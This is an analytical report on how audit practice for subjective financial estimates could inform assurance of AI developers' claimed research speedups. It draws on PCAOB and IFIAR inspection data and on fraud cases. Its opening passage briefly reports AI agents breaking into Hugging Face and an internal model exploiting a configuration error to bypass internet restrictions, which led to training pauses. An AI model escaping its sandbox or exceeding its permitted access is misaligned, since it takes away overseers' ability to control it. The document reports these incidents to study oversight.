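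In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. At first it also stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access.

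On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted Astra to more secure environments. The next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while other models' allocation rose by 17.2%. OpenAI wrote that this increase offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI published only percentages, but the proportions can be worked out from them. If Astra-class models had 100 units of computing power before the change, they lost 59.2. The other models gained 85% of that, or 50.3 units, and since this was a rise of 17.2%, they must have started with about 293. Astra's share of the total therefore fell from roughly a quarter to a tenth, and the total fell by about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a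 measure of how much a safety restriction achieves at a company that wanted it to work.

The episode is much less useful as a test of how much AI speeds up research, because the restriction applied to training runs and not to staff's use of AI. Researchers still relied heavily on agents in mid-August, while the restrictions applied. OpenAI describes extra monitoring, not a ban, for Astra's use with tools outside training. Staff who lost a training run could still ask an agent to write code for another one. A comparison of research before and after 7 August would therefore cover two periods in which staff used AI.

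The episode might instead have helped to estimate the exponent on computing power in Redwood's formula, a value that no company record contains. If computing power for experiments fell by 30% and staff carried on as before, the formula implies that research would slow by about 10% with an exponent of 0.3, 15% with 0.45 and 22% with 0.7. An auditor might be able to tell these slowdowns apart. But computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only 2%, which implies a slowdown of about 1%, far too small to detect in research output.

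The 59.2% fall is also measured from an unusual period, because most of the Astra computing power between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures. Researchers were also changing what they worked on. Recorded work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and OpenAI wrote that this growth picked up after the July incident. An outsider who saw fewer new model improvements in August couldn't tell whether researchers had worked more slowly or on something else.

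OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter also reached a record high in August, despite the restrictions. Agents may have helped staff adapt, but the average could also have risen because some people stopped running experiments and were no longer counted.

A second pause may have come closer to a test. 秦盛 (2026), in *OpenAI首席科学家预警：AI研发明年或加速突破，呼吁行业共同设限*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, quotes the company as saying it also paused "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If that included the agents staff used every day, researchers would have had to use weaker ones for more than a week.

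The published monthly figures can't settle this. The median researcher's daily spending on agents rose 62%, from about $1,500 in September to about $2,400 in October, and some of that rise could be a recovery from the pause. Daily figures would show it. OpenAI has published a chart of daily spending by the median researcher, which Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, picked out as the best illustration of how the company's work had changed. An auditor with the same series up to October could look for a drop after 20 September. If there was one, the auditor would then compare teams that relied heavily on the strongest models with teams that didn't.

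OpenAI could learn more from any future pause by planning how to end it. After the July incident, it reviewed research workloads one at a time before letting them resume, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. That order makes sense for safety, but the work that resumed early therefore differed from the work that resumed late. If a company ever has to withdraw agents from its staff, it could restore them to safety teams first and then to the other teams in random order. For a few weeks, some teams would have AI while similar teams did not, and the company would lose no time beyond what it had already lost to the pause.

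## What inspections and research show about audits of estimates

Regulators inspect a selection of audits each year and publish the results, and researchers have interviewed auditors and run experiments with them. Both kinds of evidence suggest auditors are better at confirming a company's data and arithmetic than at questioning its assumptions. This is a bad sign for reviews of AI speedup figures, which depend mostly on an assumption about how long the work would have taken without AI.

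### What a deficiency means

PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's files on a few difficult areas, such as revenue or the value of newly acquired businesses, rather than repeating the audit. They judge whether the evidence supports the opinion the auditor signed, and Part I.A of each public report covers the audits where it didn't. If the auditor of the fund's warehouse business accepted the 12% discount rate after one conversation with the manager, inspectors could call that a deficiency even if buyers were using 12%.

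Inspectors often can't tell whether the company's figure was wrong. They have only the records the auditor kept and what the company published, with no direct access to the company's managers or books, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the American audit profession, states in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts.

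That low number is reassuring about company accounts in general, but less so about Level 3 values. Anyone with the records can show that a company counted a sale twice, but a generous value within the reasonable range will seldom lead to a restatement. A speedup figure would lead to one even less often, so the only way to discover a poor review would be to read the reviewer's files.

### Results at the largest American firms

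The PCAOB inspects the six largest American audit firms every year, and it mostly picks audits it expects to be difficult. For *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), it chose 48 audits because of their risk, 12 at random, and 4 for a team that studies emerging topics. The table adds up the Big Four firms' results from that report, the KPMG report, *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). The last two columns count how often inspectors cited the standard on estimates, and all auditing standards, in describing the Part I.A deficiencies.

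| Inspection year | Audits inspected | Deficient | Deficient, chosen for risk | Deficient, chosen otherwise | Citations of AS 2501 | Citations of all standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 230 | 59 (26%) | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) | 13 | 237 |
| 2024 | 255 | 50 (20%) | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 14 | 196 |
| 2025 | 256 | 20 (8%) | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) | 3 | 47 |

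The overall rate probably overstates how often inspectors would fault an ordinary Big Four audit, because the audits they chose for risk did worse every year. But inspectors look at only part of each audit and may miss deficiencies in the rest.

Some of the largest improvements were in fair values. At KPMG, inspectors reviewed the work on investment securities in 13 audits in 2023 and found deficiencies in 7. They found deficiencies in 2 of 11 in 2024 and none of 10 in 2025. At Ernst & Young (EY), they found deficiencies in 5 of 13 audits of business combinations in 2023, mainly because auditors hadn't properly evaluated the assumptions behind the fair values of what the company had bought. In 2025, they found deficiencies in none of the 9 they reviewed.

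The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, did worse, with deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in 2025 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Failures in testing estimates were among the most common problems at both. *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (PCAOB, 2025) reports a rate of 39% for 2024 across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, down from 46% a year earlier.

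Citations of AS 2501 fell from 14 to 3, but citations of every standard fell at the same time, so the drop is not good evidence that the standard worked. AS 2501 made up about 5% of all citations in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. The standard has applied since the 2020 accounts, so it is unlikely to have caused a sudden drop in 2025. Its share of citations also understates the problems in audits of estimates, because inspectors usually cite a different standard when an auditor fails to test a company's controls over an estimate.

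### Better audits or a milder inspector

The firms say their audits improved. EY told Ho and Flook that its rate fell from 28% to 5% as a direct result of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) argues that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. Since 2025 the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's deficiency rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, instead of 8%. The PCAOB published a staff study of the decline when the rate fell the year before, but not this time. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, while the previous year's all had the same date. The post takes this as a sign that firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings from the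 drafts.

The author admits this is speculative. The spread of dates seems weak evidence, since the board could have taken longer over some reports for ordinary reasons. Inspectors still found deficiencies in a third of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton, though the author is mainly concerned about favours to the largest firms. The law keeps the drafts confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better audits.

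A similar doubt could arise over reviews of speedup figures. CAISI, which would certify the assessors under OpenAI's proposal, could lose staff or change its priorities after an election. If assessors' reports then started to look better, readers might not know whether the assessors had improved or CAISI had stopped challenging them. This would be easier to tell if CAISI published its inspection method and explained each change it made to its findings after an assessor objected.

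### International results since the revised standards

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), whose members are 56 national regulators, collects inspection results from around the world. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) covers 836 audits of listed companies by the six largest international audit networks, and 35% of the audits had at least one finding. IFIAR defines a finding much as the PCAOB does, but for an account balance or disclosure it also includes an auditor's failure to identify or address a likely material error.

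The rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 and has risen every year since. Estimates, including fair values, had the highest rate of the 17 areas in the 2025 survey, ahead of internal control testing at 14%.

| Survey year | Audits inspected for estimates | Share with a finding on estimates | Findings on assumptions per 100 of these audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 573 | 19% | 14 |
| 2022 | 562 | 17% | 14 |
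| 2023 | 538 | 18% | 10 |
| 2024 | 472 | 16% | 13 |
| 2025 | 498 | 22% | 19 |

The last column counts cases in which the auditor failed to assess whether assumptions were reasonable, including any evidence against them. These made up 95 of the 166 findings on estimates in 2025. Thirty-one findings were for failing to test the accuracy of the data, and only one was about how management had considered alternative assumptions.

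The rate looks better over the long run. FM magazine's *Global audit inspection findings show modest improvement* gives IFIAR's rate for estimates as 32% in 2016 and 29% in 2017, and the 2021 edition of the survey gives 19%. But most of the improvement came too early for the revised ISA 540 to have caused it. Inspection results take a year or two to reach the survey, so the 2021 edition probably covered mostly audits under the old standard. Later editions increasingly covered audits under the new one, and the rate rose from 17% to 22%.

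These figures don't show that the revised standard failed. Inspectors may fault more audits because the new standard requires more, so the rate could rise even as the work improves. Regulators also inspect different audits each year, and IFIAR warns against treating year-to-year changes as changes in quality. Still, if the standard had greatly improved how auditors test assumptions, some improvement should have appeared in these figures by now, and none has.

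Formal reviews haven't settled the matter either. PCAOB staff published an interim analysis of AS 2501 in December 2022, when inspectors had seen only two years of audits under it. The IAASB's review of ISA 540 began only in 2026.

### Why auditors confirm more than they question

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 experienced auditors and analysed deficiencies PCAOB inspectors had reported. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to test management's process over the other approaches. They tended to verify the parts of management's model one at a time and could overlook evidence from elsewhere that contradicted the model as a whole.

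For the warehouses, such an auditor might trace last year's cash to the leases, match the bond yield to a published source and recalculate the value. All three checks could pass even if the business's own budget showed that a third of its tenants planned to leave. The auditor might have read that budget while testing something else and not connected it with the 3% growth rate.

The researchers traced this habit mainly to the auditors' working conditions. Standards and firms' own procedures encourage auditors to work through a series of checks, and a completed check is easier to show an inspector than critical thinking. The interviews took place before the standards were revised, and 24 people are too few to show how common the habit is. But the 95 findings in IFIAR's latest survey look very similar, as do the deficiencies the PCAOB's staff see at smaller firms. Some auditors at those firms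 never identified the significant assumptions, and others only matched them to a document.

The form of the evidence can have a similar effect. In *Use of High Quantification Evidence in Fair Value Audits*, Joe, Vandervelde and Wu (2017) had auditors plan their tests of a client's fair value, and varied how much of the client's evidence was numerical and how risky its control environment was. At the riskier client, auditors who received more numerical evidence directed more of their testing to the inputs they could check objectively and less to the subjective ones, even though the higher risk called for more testing of the subjective inputs.

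Auditors may also avoid awkward questions to protect their performance ratings. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that supervisors rated auditors lower when justified extra work had turned up no misstatement. An auditor who spends 30 hours on the last 3 percentage points of a discount rate will usually finish without proof that the rate was wrong, and so may be rated lower for the work.

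A review of a speedup survey could easily go the same way. Suppose a reviewer of Anthropic's March 2026 poll checked all 130 answers and found that the company had recorded an answer of 1 as a 4. Correcting it would lower the geometric mean from 4 to 3.96. If the respondents had misunderstood the question, as METR suspects they did, the true figure might be 1.5. The reviewer would find the recording error within a day and could document it fully. To find the misunderstanding, the reviewer would have to interview respondents and perhaps ask for a trial, and might still have nothing definite to report.

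Activity counts such as OpenAI's agent-workdays make this problem worse, because a reviewer could spend weeks checking the logs. A client could also supply more of this data than the reviewer requested, and Joe and colleagues' result suggests this might draw attention away from the estimate of work without AI. One remedy would be to allocate review hours to each assumption before the data arrive, with most of them going to whether people can judge their own speedup.

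### Starting from the company's number

Experimental evidence suggests that auditors anchor on management's view. In *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (2008), Earley, Hoffman and Joe asked auditors to rate the seriousness of a weakness in internal controls. Those who knew that management had classed it as less serious tended to rate it as less serious too. Rating a control weakness is different from valuing an asset, but in both tasks auditors have to form their own judgment after hearing the client's.

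In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley, Kadous and Young (2015) tested a way to make auditors more critical. They prompted some auditors to weigh whether to do something and others to plan how to do it. All of them then evaluated an estimate that was unreasonable in light of evidence from other parts of the audit. The first group was better at noticing the contradictory evidence and judging the estimate unreasonable. This result is encouraging because the prompt was brief, but nobody knows whether its effect would last through a three-month audit with a deadline.

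Reviewers of speedup figures can't avoid the company's number once it is public. Anyone who now examines Anthropic's staff survey has probably read that the answer was around 4, so an estimate of 2 may seem cautious, though it might seem generous if they had first read Redwood's guess of 1.55. A company could reduce this problem by giving reviewers its raw data before it publishes anything, and reviewers could record their own range, with reasons, before they open the company's calculation. They should also write down in advance what evidence would convince them that the speedup was below 1.2, because people who have to do this are less likely to explain such evidence away later.

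### Relying on specialists

Auditors often pass the hardest assumptions to valuation specialists. In IFIAR's 2025 survey, regulators reported findings on the use of experts and specialists in 6% of the 395 audits where they inspected it, compared with 22% for estimates. Auditors may be using specialists well, or regulators may have recorded some problems with specialists' work under estimates.

For *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (2020), Griffith interviewed auditors and the valuation specialists who work with them. She found that the auditors, who are responsible for the audit, tended to make the specialists' work conform to their own view. A specialist's doubt can therefore disappear before the auditors issue their opinion, and an inspector who reads the final file may not learn of it.

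A specialist in discount rates can usually find work with many audit firms and clients, but the few specialists in AI speedup borrow from one another's models and depend on a handful of developers for data. An organization that lost a developer's trust could lose the data it needs. None of this suggests that anyone skewed a result, and METR has sharply criticized Anthropic's methods.

Written independence rules help but are not enough on their own. Accountants have had detailed rules for decades, yet in 2025 PCAOB inspectors still reported apparent breaches involving financial relationships at each of the four largest firms. Speedup specialists would need at least a public list of each specialist's past jobs with developers and anything developers have given them, including computing credits and data access.

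They could also publish their disagreements, as Kwa did with his METR colleagues' objections. If an auditor had hired him as a specialist and reported only the 2.8 figure, readers would not have known that anyone at METR disputed it.

### Where audits have restrained bias

Audits of estimates seem to reduce bias. *Auditor reputation and earnings management* (Kanagaretnam, Lim and Lobo, 2010) studied banks in 29 countries. Banks with Big Five auditors, or with auditors who specialized in banking, were less likely to narrowly avoid a loss or narrowly beat the previous year's profit. They were also less likely to raise profits through unusually low loan-loss provisions. When both characteristics were tested together, only specialization in banking still mattered. Banks choose their auditors, so careful banks may prefer specialists. But the result fits the view that auditors need to know a business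 to challenge its estimates. For speedup figures, someone who has managed research staff might therefore make a better reviewer than someone who has only checked surveys.

There is fairly good evidence that inspections improve audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't, because some countries refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in controls and more doubts about companies' survival, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing their earnings. The study covered whole audits, not just estimates. The drop in deficiencies in KPMG's work on securities also suggests that a firm can improve its audits of a particular kind of fair value after repeated criticism, though the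 inspectors may instead have become easier to satisfy.

Rules have a weaker record, at least on assumptions. Firms have changed their procedures in response to inspections and the new standards. PCAOB staff describe smaller firms that now require two partners to review the work on estimates, and one that links each likely source of error to a particular part of the calculation. These steps probably catch missing work, such as a significant assumption that nobody tested. It is much less clear whether they lead auditors to ask harder questions about the assumptions they do test, and IFIAR's figures show little sign of it.

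Most of the evidence that training helps comes from experiments like the one on mindsets, in which researchers built the case themselves and so knew which estimate was unreasonable. Nobody has that knowledge about a real speedup figure, so whoever certifies reviewers would also have to construct cases. They could write a file for an imaginary developer whose AI makes staff 1.4 times as productive. The file would include a poll with a mean speedup of 4, calculated without error, and one project record showing that half the work would never have been done by hand. A reviewer who accepted the 4 would clearly be wrong.

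## Level 3 values that auditors accepted

Inspectors judge whether auditors did enough work, not whether the values in the accounts were right. Share prices and comparisons of the values that different owners report for the same asset give some evidence about the values. Regulators have also examined a few bad valuations in detail, and two of those cases show what the auditors missed.

### What investors pay for a dollar of Level 3 assets

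A value-relevance study measures how closely share prices follow the amounts in companies' accounts. Suppose two banks are identical except for an extra dollar of Level 3 assets per share at one of them. If that bank's shares trade 87 cents higher, investors are pricing the extra dollar at 87 cents. No two banks are that similar, so researchers use data from hundreds of banks to fit an equation that relates share price to earnings and to each kind of asset and liability. The coefficient on Level 3 assets is the price investors put on a dollar of them, and a coefficient of 1 means that they accept the reported value in full.

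*FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms* (2010) summarizes a study by Song, Thomas and Yi of American banks in the first three quarters of 2008, soon after banks began disclosing the three levels. The study found that investors priced Level 3 assets below Level 1 and 2 assets. *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157* (Goh, Li and colleagues, 2015) gives that study's prices as about 97 cents on the dollar for Levels 1 and 2 and 68 cents for Level 3, and extends the work to the end of 2011 with almost 6,900 quarterly observations.

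| Year | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Assets not at fair value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.79 | $0.78 |
| 2009 | $1.07 | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.89 |
| 2010 | $1.04 | $1.00 | $0.88 | $0.94 |
| 2011 | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.88 | $0.91 |

By 2011 the difference between Level 3 and the other levels was no longer statistically significant. In 2008 investors discounted the assets in the last column, which at a bank are mostly loans, as heavily as Level 3 assets, so they seem to have distrusted most bank assets that had no market price.

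A discount can mean that investors expect honest errors, suspect bias or worry that the asset would be hard to sell. Goh and colleagues tested for suspicion by checking whether investors discounted Level 3 assets more at banks that had reported larger gains on them. They found no such effect, and infer that manipulation was probably not investors' main concern. The evidence from liabilities is mixed. Investors who suspected banks of understating their liabilities would deduct more than a dollar from the share price for each dollar of Level 3 liabilities. Song and colleagues found a deduction of more than a dollar, but Goh and colleagues found one of only 87 cents.

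These results are fairly fragile. Half of the observations in the 2015 study had 4 cents or less of Level 3 assets per share, against an average of $3.60, so the Level 3 coefficient depends on a minority of banks. The steady fall in price from Level 1 to Level 3 also disappeared when the study divided everything by total assets instead of by the number of shares.

Stronger governance seems to narrow the discount on Level 3 assets. Song and colleagues found that investors valued a dollar of Level 3 assets at 6 cents at banks with weak governance, which was not significantly different from zero, and at 82 cents at banks with strong governance. But investors also valued a dollar of Level 1 assets at only 81 cents at the weakly governed banks, against $1.01 at the others. Level 1 values come straight from an exchange and a poor board can hardly distort them, so part of the difference between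 the groups must come from something else about the banks. Even so, the gap between Level 1 and Level 3 was 75 cents in the weak group and 19 cents in the strong one.

There is less evidence about auditors. *Market Pricing of Banks' Fair Value Assets Reported under Sfas 157* (Goh, Ng and Ow Yong, 2009), an early conference paper on 2008 data, found that investors priced fair values higher, especially model-based ones, at banks with better auditors. The abstract of the 2015 article, whose authors include all three, doesn't mention auditors. Well-run banks may also choose better auditors, in which case investors could be paying for how well the bank is run.

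After the crisis, investors on average accepted most of the value that banks reported for their audited Level 3 holdings. But an average can't show whether a particular value is right, and investors mostly see the same accounts as everyone else.

### The same bond in several owners' accounts

A bond's exit price doesn't depend on who owns it, so two insurers that hold the same bond on the same day should report the same value. American insurers report their holdings to regulators bond by bond, which makes it possible to check whether they do.

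In *Strategic estimation of asset fair values*, Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova (2018) compared each insurer's value for a security with the consensus among all the insurers that held it. If the consensus for a bond is 96 and one insurer reports 99, that insurer has inflated the value by 3. Self-estimated values were higher, whatever level the insurer reported. Inflation was also higher, and self-estimation more likely, when an insurer reported a bond as Level 3 and the consensus was Level 2. Insurers with stronger incentives to look financially healthy were more likely to estimate values themselves.

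Honest disagreement shouldn't produce higher values at the insurers with the most to gain from them, though a lone insurer at 99 might know something the others don't. Hanley and colleagues also found that listed insurers that inflated values in this way may have hidden it by labelling their inputs Level 2. An auditor who asks hard questions only about Level 3 values could miss those bonds.

In the working paper *Internal Models, Make Believe Prices, and Bond Market Cornering*, Sen and Sharma (2020) found that American life insurers used internal models to inflate the values of corporate bonds. They estimate that the insurers' regulatory capital fell by $9 billion to $18 billion more in the 2008 crisis than reported. Supervision discouraged the practice only where a close benchmark for the price existed. In response, insurers shifted toward bonds that were harder to check, and bought so much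 of some small issues that few other holders' valuations were left for comparison.

Companies also estimate the fair value of their own debts, as do the investors who hold them. *Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Berfeld, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sets of estimates and found that the issuers' tended to fall at the extremes of the range. An issuer's estimate could be extreme because the issuer knows its own business best or because it has the most at stake. An AI developer estimating its own speedup is in the same position, but there is no range of outside estimates of the same quantity.

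### Miller Energy and KPMG

*Miller Energy Resources* (Crumbley and Ma, 2022) describes a small Tennessee oil company whose shares had often traded below a dollar. Miller hired KPMG as its auditor in 2011. It had recently bought oil and gas properties in Alaska for less than $5 million and valued them in its accounts at about half a billion dollars.

A buyer sometimes gets a bargain, for instance from a seller who needs cash quickly, and accounting rules require the buyer to record the purchase at fair value rather than at the price it paid. But if the gain is a hundred times the price, either every other possible buyer missed a very large profit or something is wrong with the valuation.

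Several inputs were wrong. The SEC found that David Hall, who ran the Alaskan subsidiary, had materially understated the expense projections behind the value of the oil and gas reserves. Projected costs have a large effect on such a value. Suppose a field brings in 100 million a year and costs 90 million to run, leaving 10 million. Cutting the projected costs by a third raises that to 40 million and makes the same reserves look four times as valuable. The SEC also found that Hall had altered an insurance report to make it look like an outside party's estimate of what it would cost to replace the company's fixed assets. The company had also counted some of those assets twice.

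KPMG gave the accounts an unqualified opinion. The SEC (2017) faulted the firm for misjudging the risk of taking on this client and for not staffing the audit properly. It also said that KPMG and the partner in charge didn't adequately address facts they knew that should have raised serious doubts about the valuation. KPMG paid more than $6.2 million, including all it had earned from auditing Miller. The partner paid $25,000 and accepted a suspension, and could apply for reinstatement after two years. Neither admitted or denied the findings.

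Outsiders spotted the problem first. According to Loy, in *Miller Energy fights securities lawsuit*, investors who sued the company said that a report on the website The Street Sweeper had exposed the asset values. Miller said the case had no merit. Crumbley and Ma date the first public doubts to July 2011. KPMG still issued clean opinions after that, and by late 2013 the share price had reached nearly $9. The SEC didn't accuse the company of fraud until August 2015. So for at least two years, the auditor and the stock market accepted a value that anyone could have questioned by comparing it with the purchase price.

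### Infinity Q's swaps

At Infinity Q, a New York investment firm, the auditor commissioned an independent valuation. The result was close to the firm's own figure because the founder had forged the document the valuer used.

Infinity Q ran a mutual fund and a hedge fund that held many variance swaps, which are contracts traded off-exchange whose payment depends on how much a share index or similar asset fluctuates. In some of them, only days when the index is within an agreed range (a "corridor") count toward the payment. Infinity Q told investors that an independent pricing service valued the swaps. *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of New York Based Investment Adviser*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, identifies it as a Bloomberg service. But Infinity Q's founder, James Velissaris, could change the computer code and the inputs himself.

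The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) describes how Velissaris manipulated the valuations. One swap counted only days when the index was within a corridor, above 2,333.8 and below 3,667.4. Velissaris replaced the "and" in the code with "or", so every day counted, and the swap's value rose by about $5 million. He entered as many as 430 trading days in a year, when the usual figure is 252. He also entered wrong dates and chose models that couldn't account for a corridor. He could choose from as many as 90 sets of market volatility estimates, and he used different ones for similar swaps depending on which side of the contract the fund was on.

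By the end of September 2020, the two funds had together overstated their assets by about $1 billion. Between 2019 and February 2021, Velissaris received at least $26.9 million from the firm's profits, on top of his salary and bonuses.

In the mutual fund's 2020 audit, the auditor asked an outside expert to value a swap that the fund had valued at more than $22 million. When Velissaris learned which swap the auditor had picked, he lowered the bottom of the corridor in the term sheet, which sets out the contract's terms, and had colleagues replace the original in the auditor's online files. The expert correctly valued the contract described in the altered term sheet. During the hedge fund's audit the following February, the auditor noticed that Infinity Q had deleted and replaced some documents and asked Velissaris why. He said the firm had been finalizing its review.

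The auditor could have asked the other party to the swap for the term sheet. That party had its own copy and no reason to help Infinity Q, and it would also have had its own valuation. By 2020 several other valuations of the same contracts existed.

| Swap | Infinity Q's value | Second figure | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an international share fund, November 2020 | $8.5 million, in the mutual fund | $10.7 million | Infinity Q's own hedge fund, which held an equal share of the same trade |
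| On the Russell 2000 index, May 2020 | $15.8 million | About $72,000 | The other party to the contract, a day later |
| The swap the auditor chose, August 2020 | Over $22 million | $4.6 million | A later valuation from the real term sheet |
| The same swap, December 2020 | | About $4 million | The settlement |

Other warnings were visible without a second figure for comparison. The mutual fund's public report for February 2020 listed two swaps at values that were possible only if volatility were negative, which it can't be. In December 2019, Infinity Q's chief compliance officer had told Velissaris that one trading partner's values differed "substantially" from the firm's. The SEC later charged another insider, Scott Lindell, with failing to act on several warning signs.

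The SEC uncovered the fraud. It began asking about Infinity Q's valuations in May 2020, and Velissaris sent it altered documents too. In January 2021, SEC staff obtained read-only access to the funds' portfolios in the pricing service. They found the edited "or" and changed it back to "and", and the value dropped. The funds later sold their swaps for hundreds of millions of dollars less than the stated values. Velissaris pleaded guilty to securities fraud in November 2022, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison the following April, according to the SEC.

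### Second figures for AI speedups

The problems with these valuations were usually found by comparing them with a second figure for the same thing, such as a purchase price, a rival holder's value or the other party's records. A reviewer of a speedup figure has far fewer figures to compare it with.

The closest equivalent to the insurer study would be one survey that a third party runs at several developers, as Redwood proposed. The existing surveys can't be used to compare developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI asked their staff different questions and METR's sample was too haphazard.

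Asking every developer the same questions would help less than it does with bonds, because a bond has one exit price whoever holds it, while two developers can have different speedups. If staff at one reported a speedup of 4 and staff at the other 1.5, the gap could be real. The survey would need a shared measure to compare the answers against. For example, both developers could have a random sample of their staff do the same 20 standard tasks, half with AI and half without. If both groups were 1.8 times as fast with AI, most of the gap between 4 and 1.5 would probably come from how people answered, or from work unlike the 20 tasks.

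Developers could also apply their own methods to the same piece of work. Epoch AI came close to this when it had three AI models estimate hours for the same public code changes, and their estimates differed widely. If two developers each ran their method on the same 100 public code changes and one got 500 hours and the other 200, the first developer's published speedups would be 2.5 times the second's for identical work. Readers would then know that they couldn't compare the two companies' figures, though not which method was right. Neither company would have to reveal anything about its own research.

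Auditors could look for contradictions among one developer's figures, like the mismatch between Infinity Q's two funds, but this works only if the figures share a definition. Infinity Q had promised investors it would use one price for both funds, so $8.5 million and $10.7 million couldn't both be right. Anthropic's figures for staff productivity and overall progress describe different quantities, so a gap between them is not a contradiction.

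A bank can confirm the terms of a swap it entered, but a speedup has no counterparty to confirm it. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a developer bought, but it has no record of how long the research would have taken without AI. A reviewer can get the wording of a staff survey from the people who received it instead of relying on the company's copy. Read-only access to the survey tool would also be better than an exported spreadsheet, because the tool may keep a history of edits. Velissaris often changed the code when doing so raised a value and rarely when it lowered one. A reviewer could similarly count how many of a company's late changes to its exclusions raised the average speedup and how many lowered it.

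There is no purchase price either, since nobody buys a speedup. A developer's spending on agents for its own staff is a distant substitute. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent computing a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, or $600,000 over 250 working days. If OpenAI could have hired another researcher for the same amount and sensibly chose agents instead, it must think the agents are worth at least one extra person, a parallel labor acceleration of 2 or more. But the computing costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, and researchers who don't pay for their agents may use them wastefully. Both would lower that minimum, perhaps by a lot.

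Sen and Sharma's result suggests that if outsiders check only the figures that are easy to compare, companies may switch to ones that are harder to compare. Insurers moved into bonds with no benchmark, and an AI developer could similarly stop publishing merged code per engineer and rely on an index that it designed and its own model scores. The developer might have good reasons for the change, since merged code is a poor measure of research. A rule requiring every developer to report at least one common figure, by the same method each quarter, would preserve a basis for comparison while leaving companies free to add other measures.

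## What an assurance report could say and who could sign it

If the bank with the 200 million loan-loss allowance gets a clean audit opinion, readers know that its statements as a whole are fair in all material respects, but not whether the auditor would have chosen 200 million. American auditors of most listed companies must also describe what the PCAOB's AS 3101 calls critical audit matters. These are matters that the auditor had to raise with the board's audit committee, that relate to material accounts or disclosures, and that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment.

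For the bank, the auditor might explain that the allowance depends on an economic forecast with little evidence behind it, and describe how a specialist reran the loss model with other forecasts. The report usually doesn't include how wide the range of reasonable allowances was. It must state that the auditor is not giving a separate opinion on the allowance.

An auditor's opinion on the financial statements doesn't cover a speedup figure, even if both appear in the same prospectus, so the figure would need its own report under the attestation standards. That report could usefully describe the hardest judgment involved, as audit reports can.

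### Three forms of report

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) allows practitioners to give reasonable or limited assurance on many kinds of figures if the criteria are suitable. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) based its own standards for these two services on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Practitioners also offer a service that provides no assurance.

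| Form of report | What the signer tells readers | American name |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | An opinion that the figure meets the criteria | Examination |
| Limited assurance | That the work turned up nothing to suggest a material error | Review |
| Agreed-upon procedures | What the signer did and found, with no conclusion | Agreed-upon procedures |

A developer can't make up for a vague survey question by asking for limited instead of reasonable assurance, because the IAASB treats criteria that are unsuitable for one as unsuitable for the other. Limited assurance involves less work, and the report must tell readers that they are getting substantially less assurance as a result.

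The IAASB suggests using "properly prepared" in the conclusion when the criteria describe a method, and "fairly stated" when they require a fair picture of the facts. A survey average can be properly prepared under a company's written rules even if every respondent overestimated how much AI sped up their work. ISAE 3000 lets a practitioner give separate conclusions on different parts of a figure, at different levels of assurance. A report could therefore give reasonable assurance on the hours staff worked and none on the hours they would have needed without AI.

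If something is wrong, the practitioner has three options. If a developer left one team out of its survey, the practitioner could give a qualified conclusion, which accepts the figure "except for" that omission. If the developer reported a speedup of 4 when its own rules give 2.5, the practitioner could give an adverse conclusion, which states that the figure is wrong. If the developer refused to show the individual answers, the practitioner would probably have to disclaim a conclusion, stating that there wasn't enough evidence to reach one.

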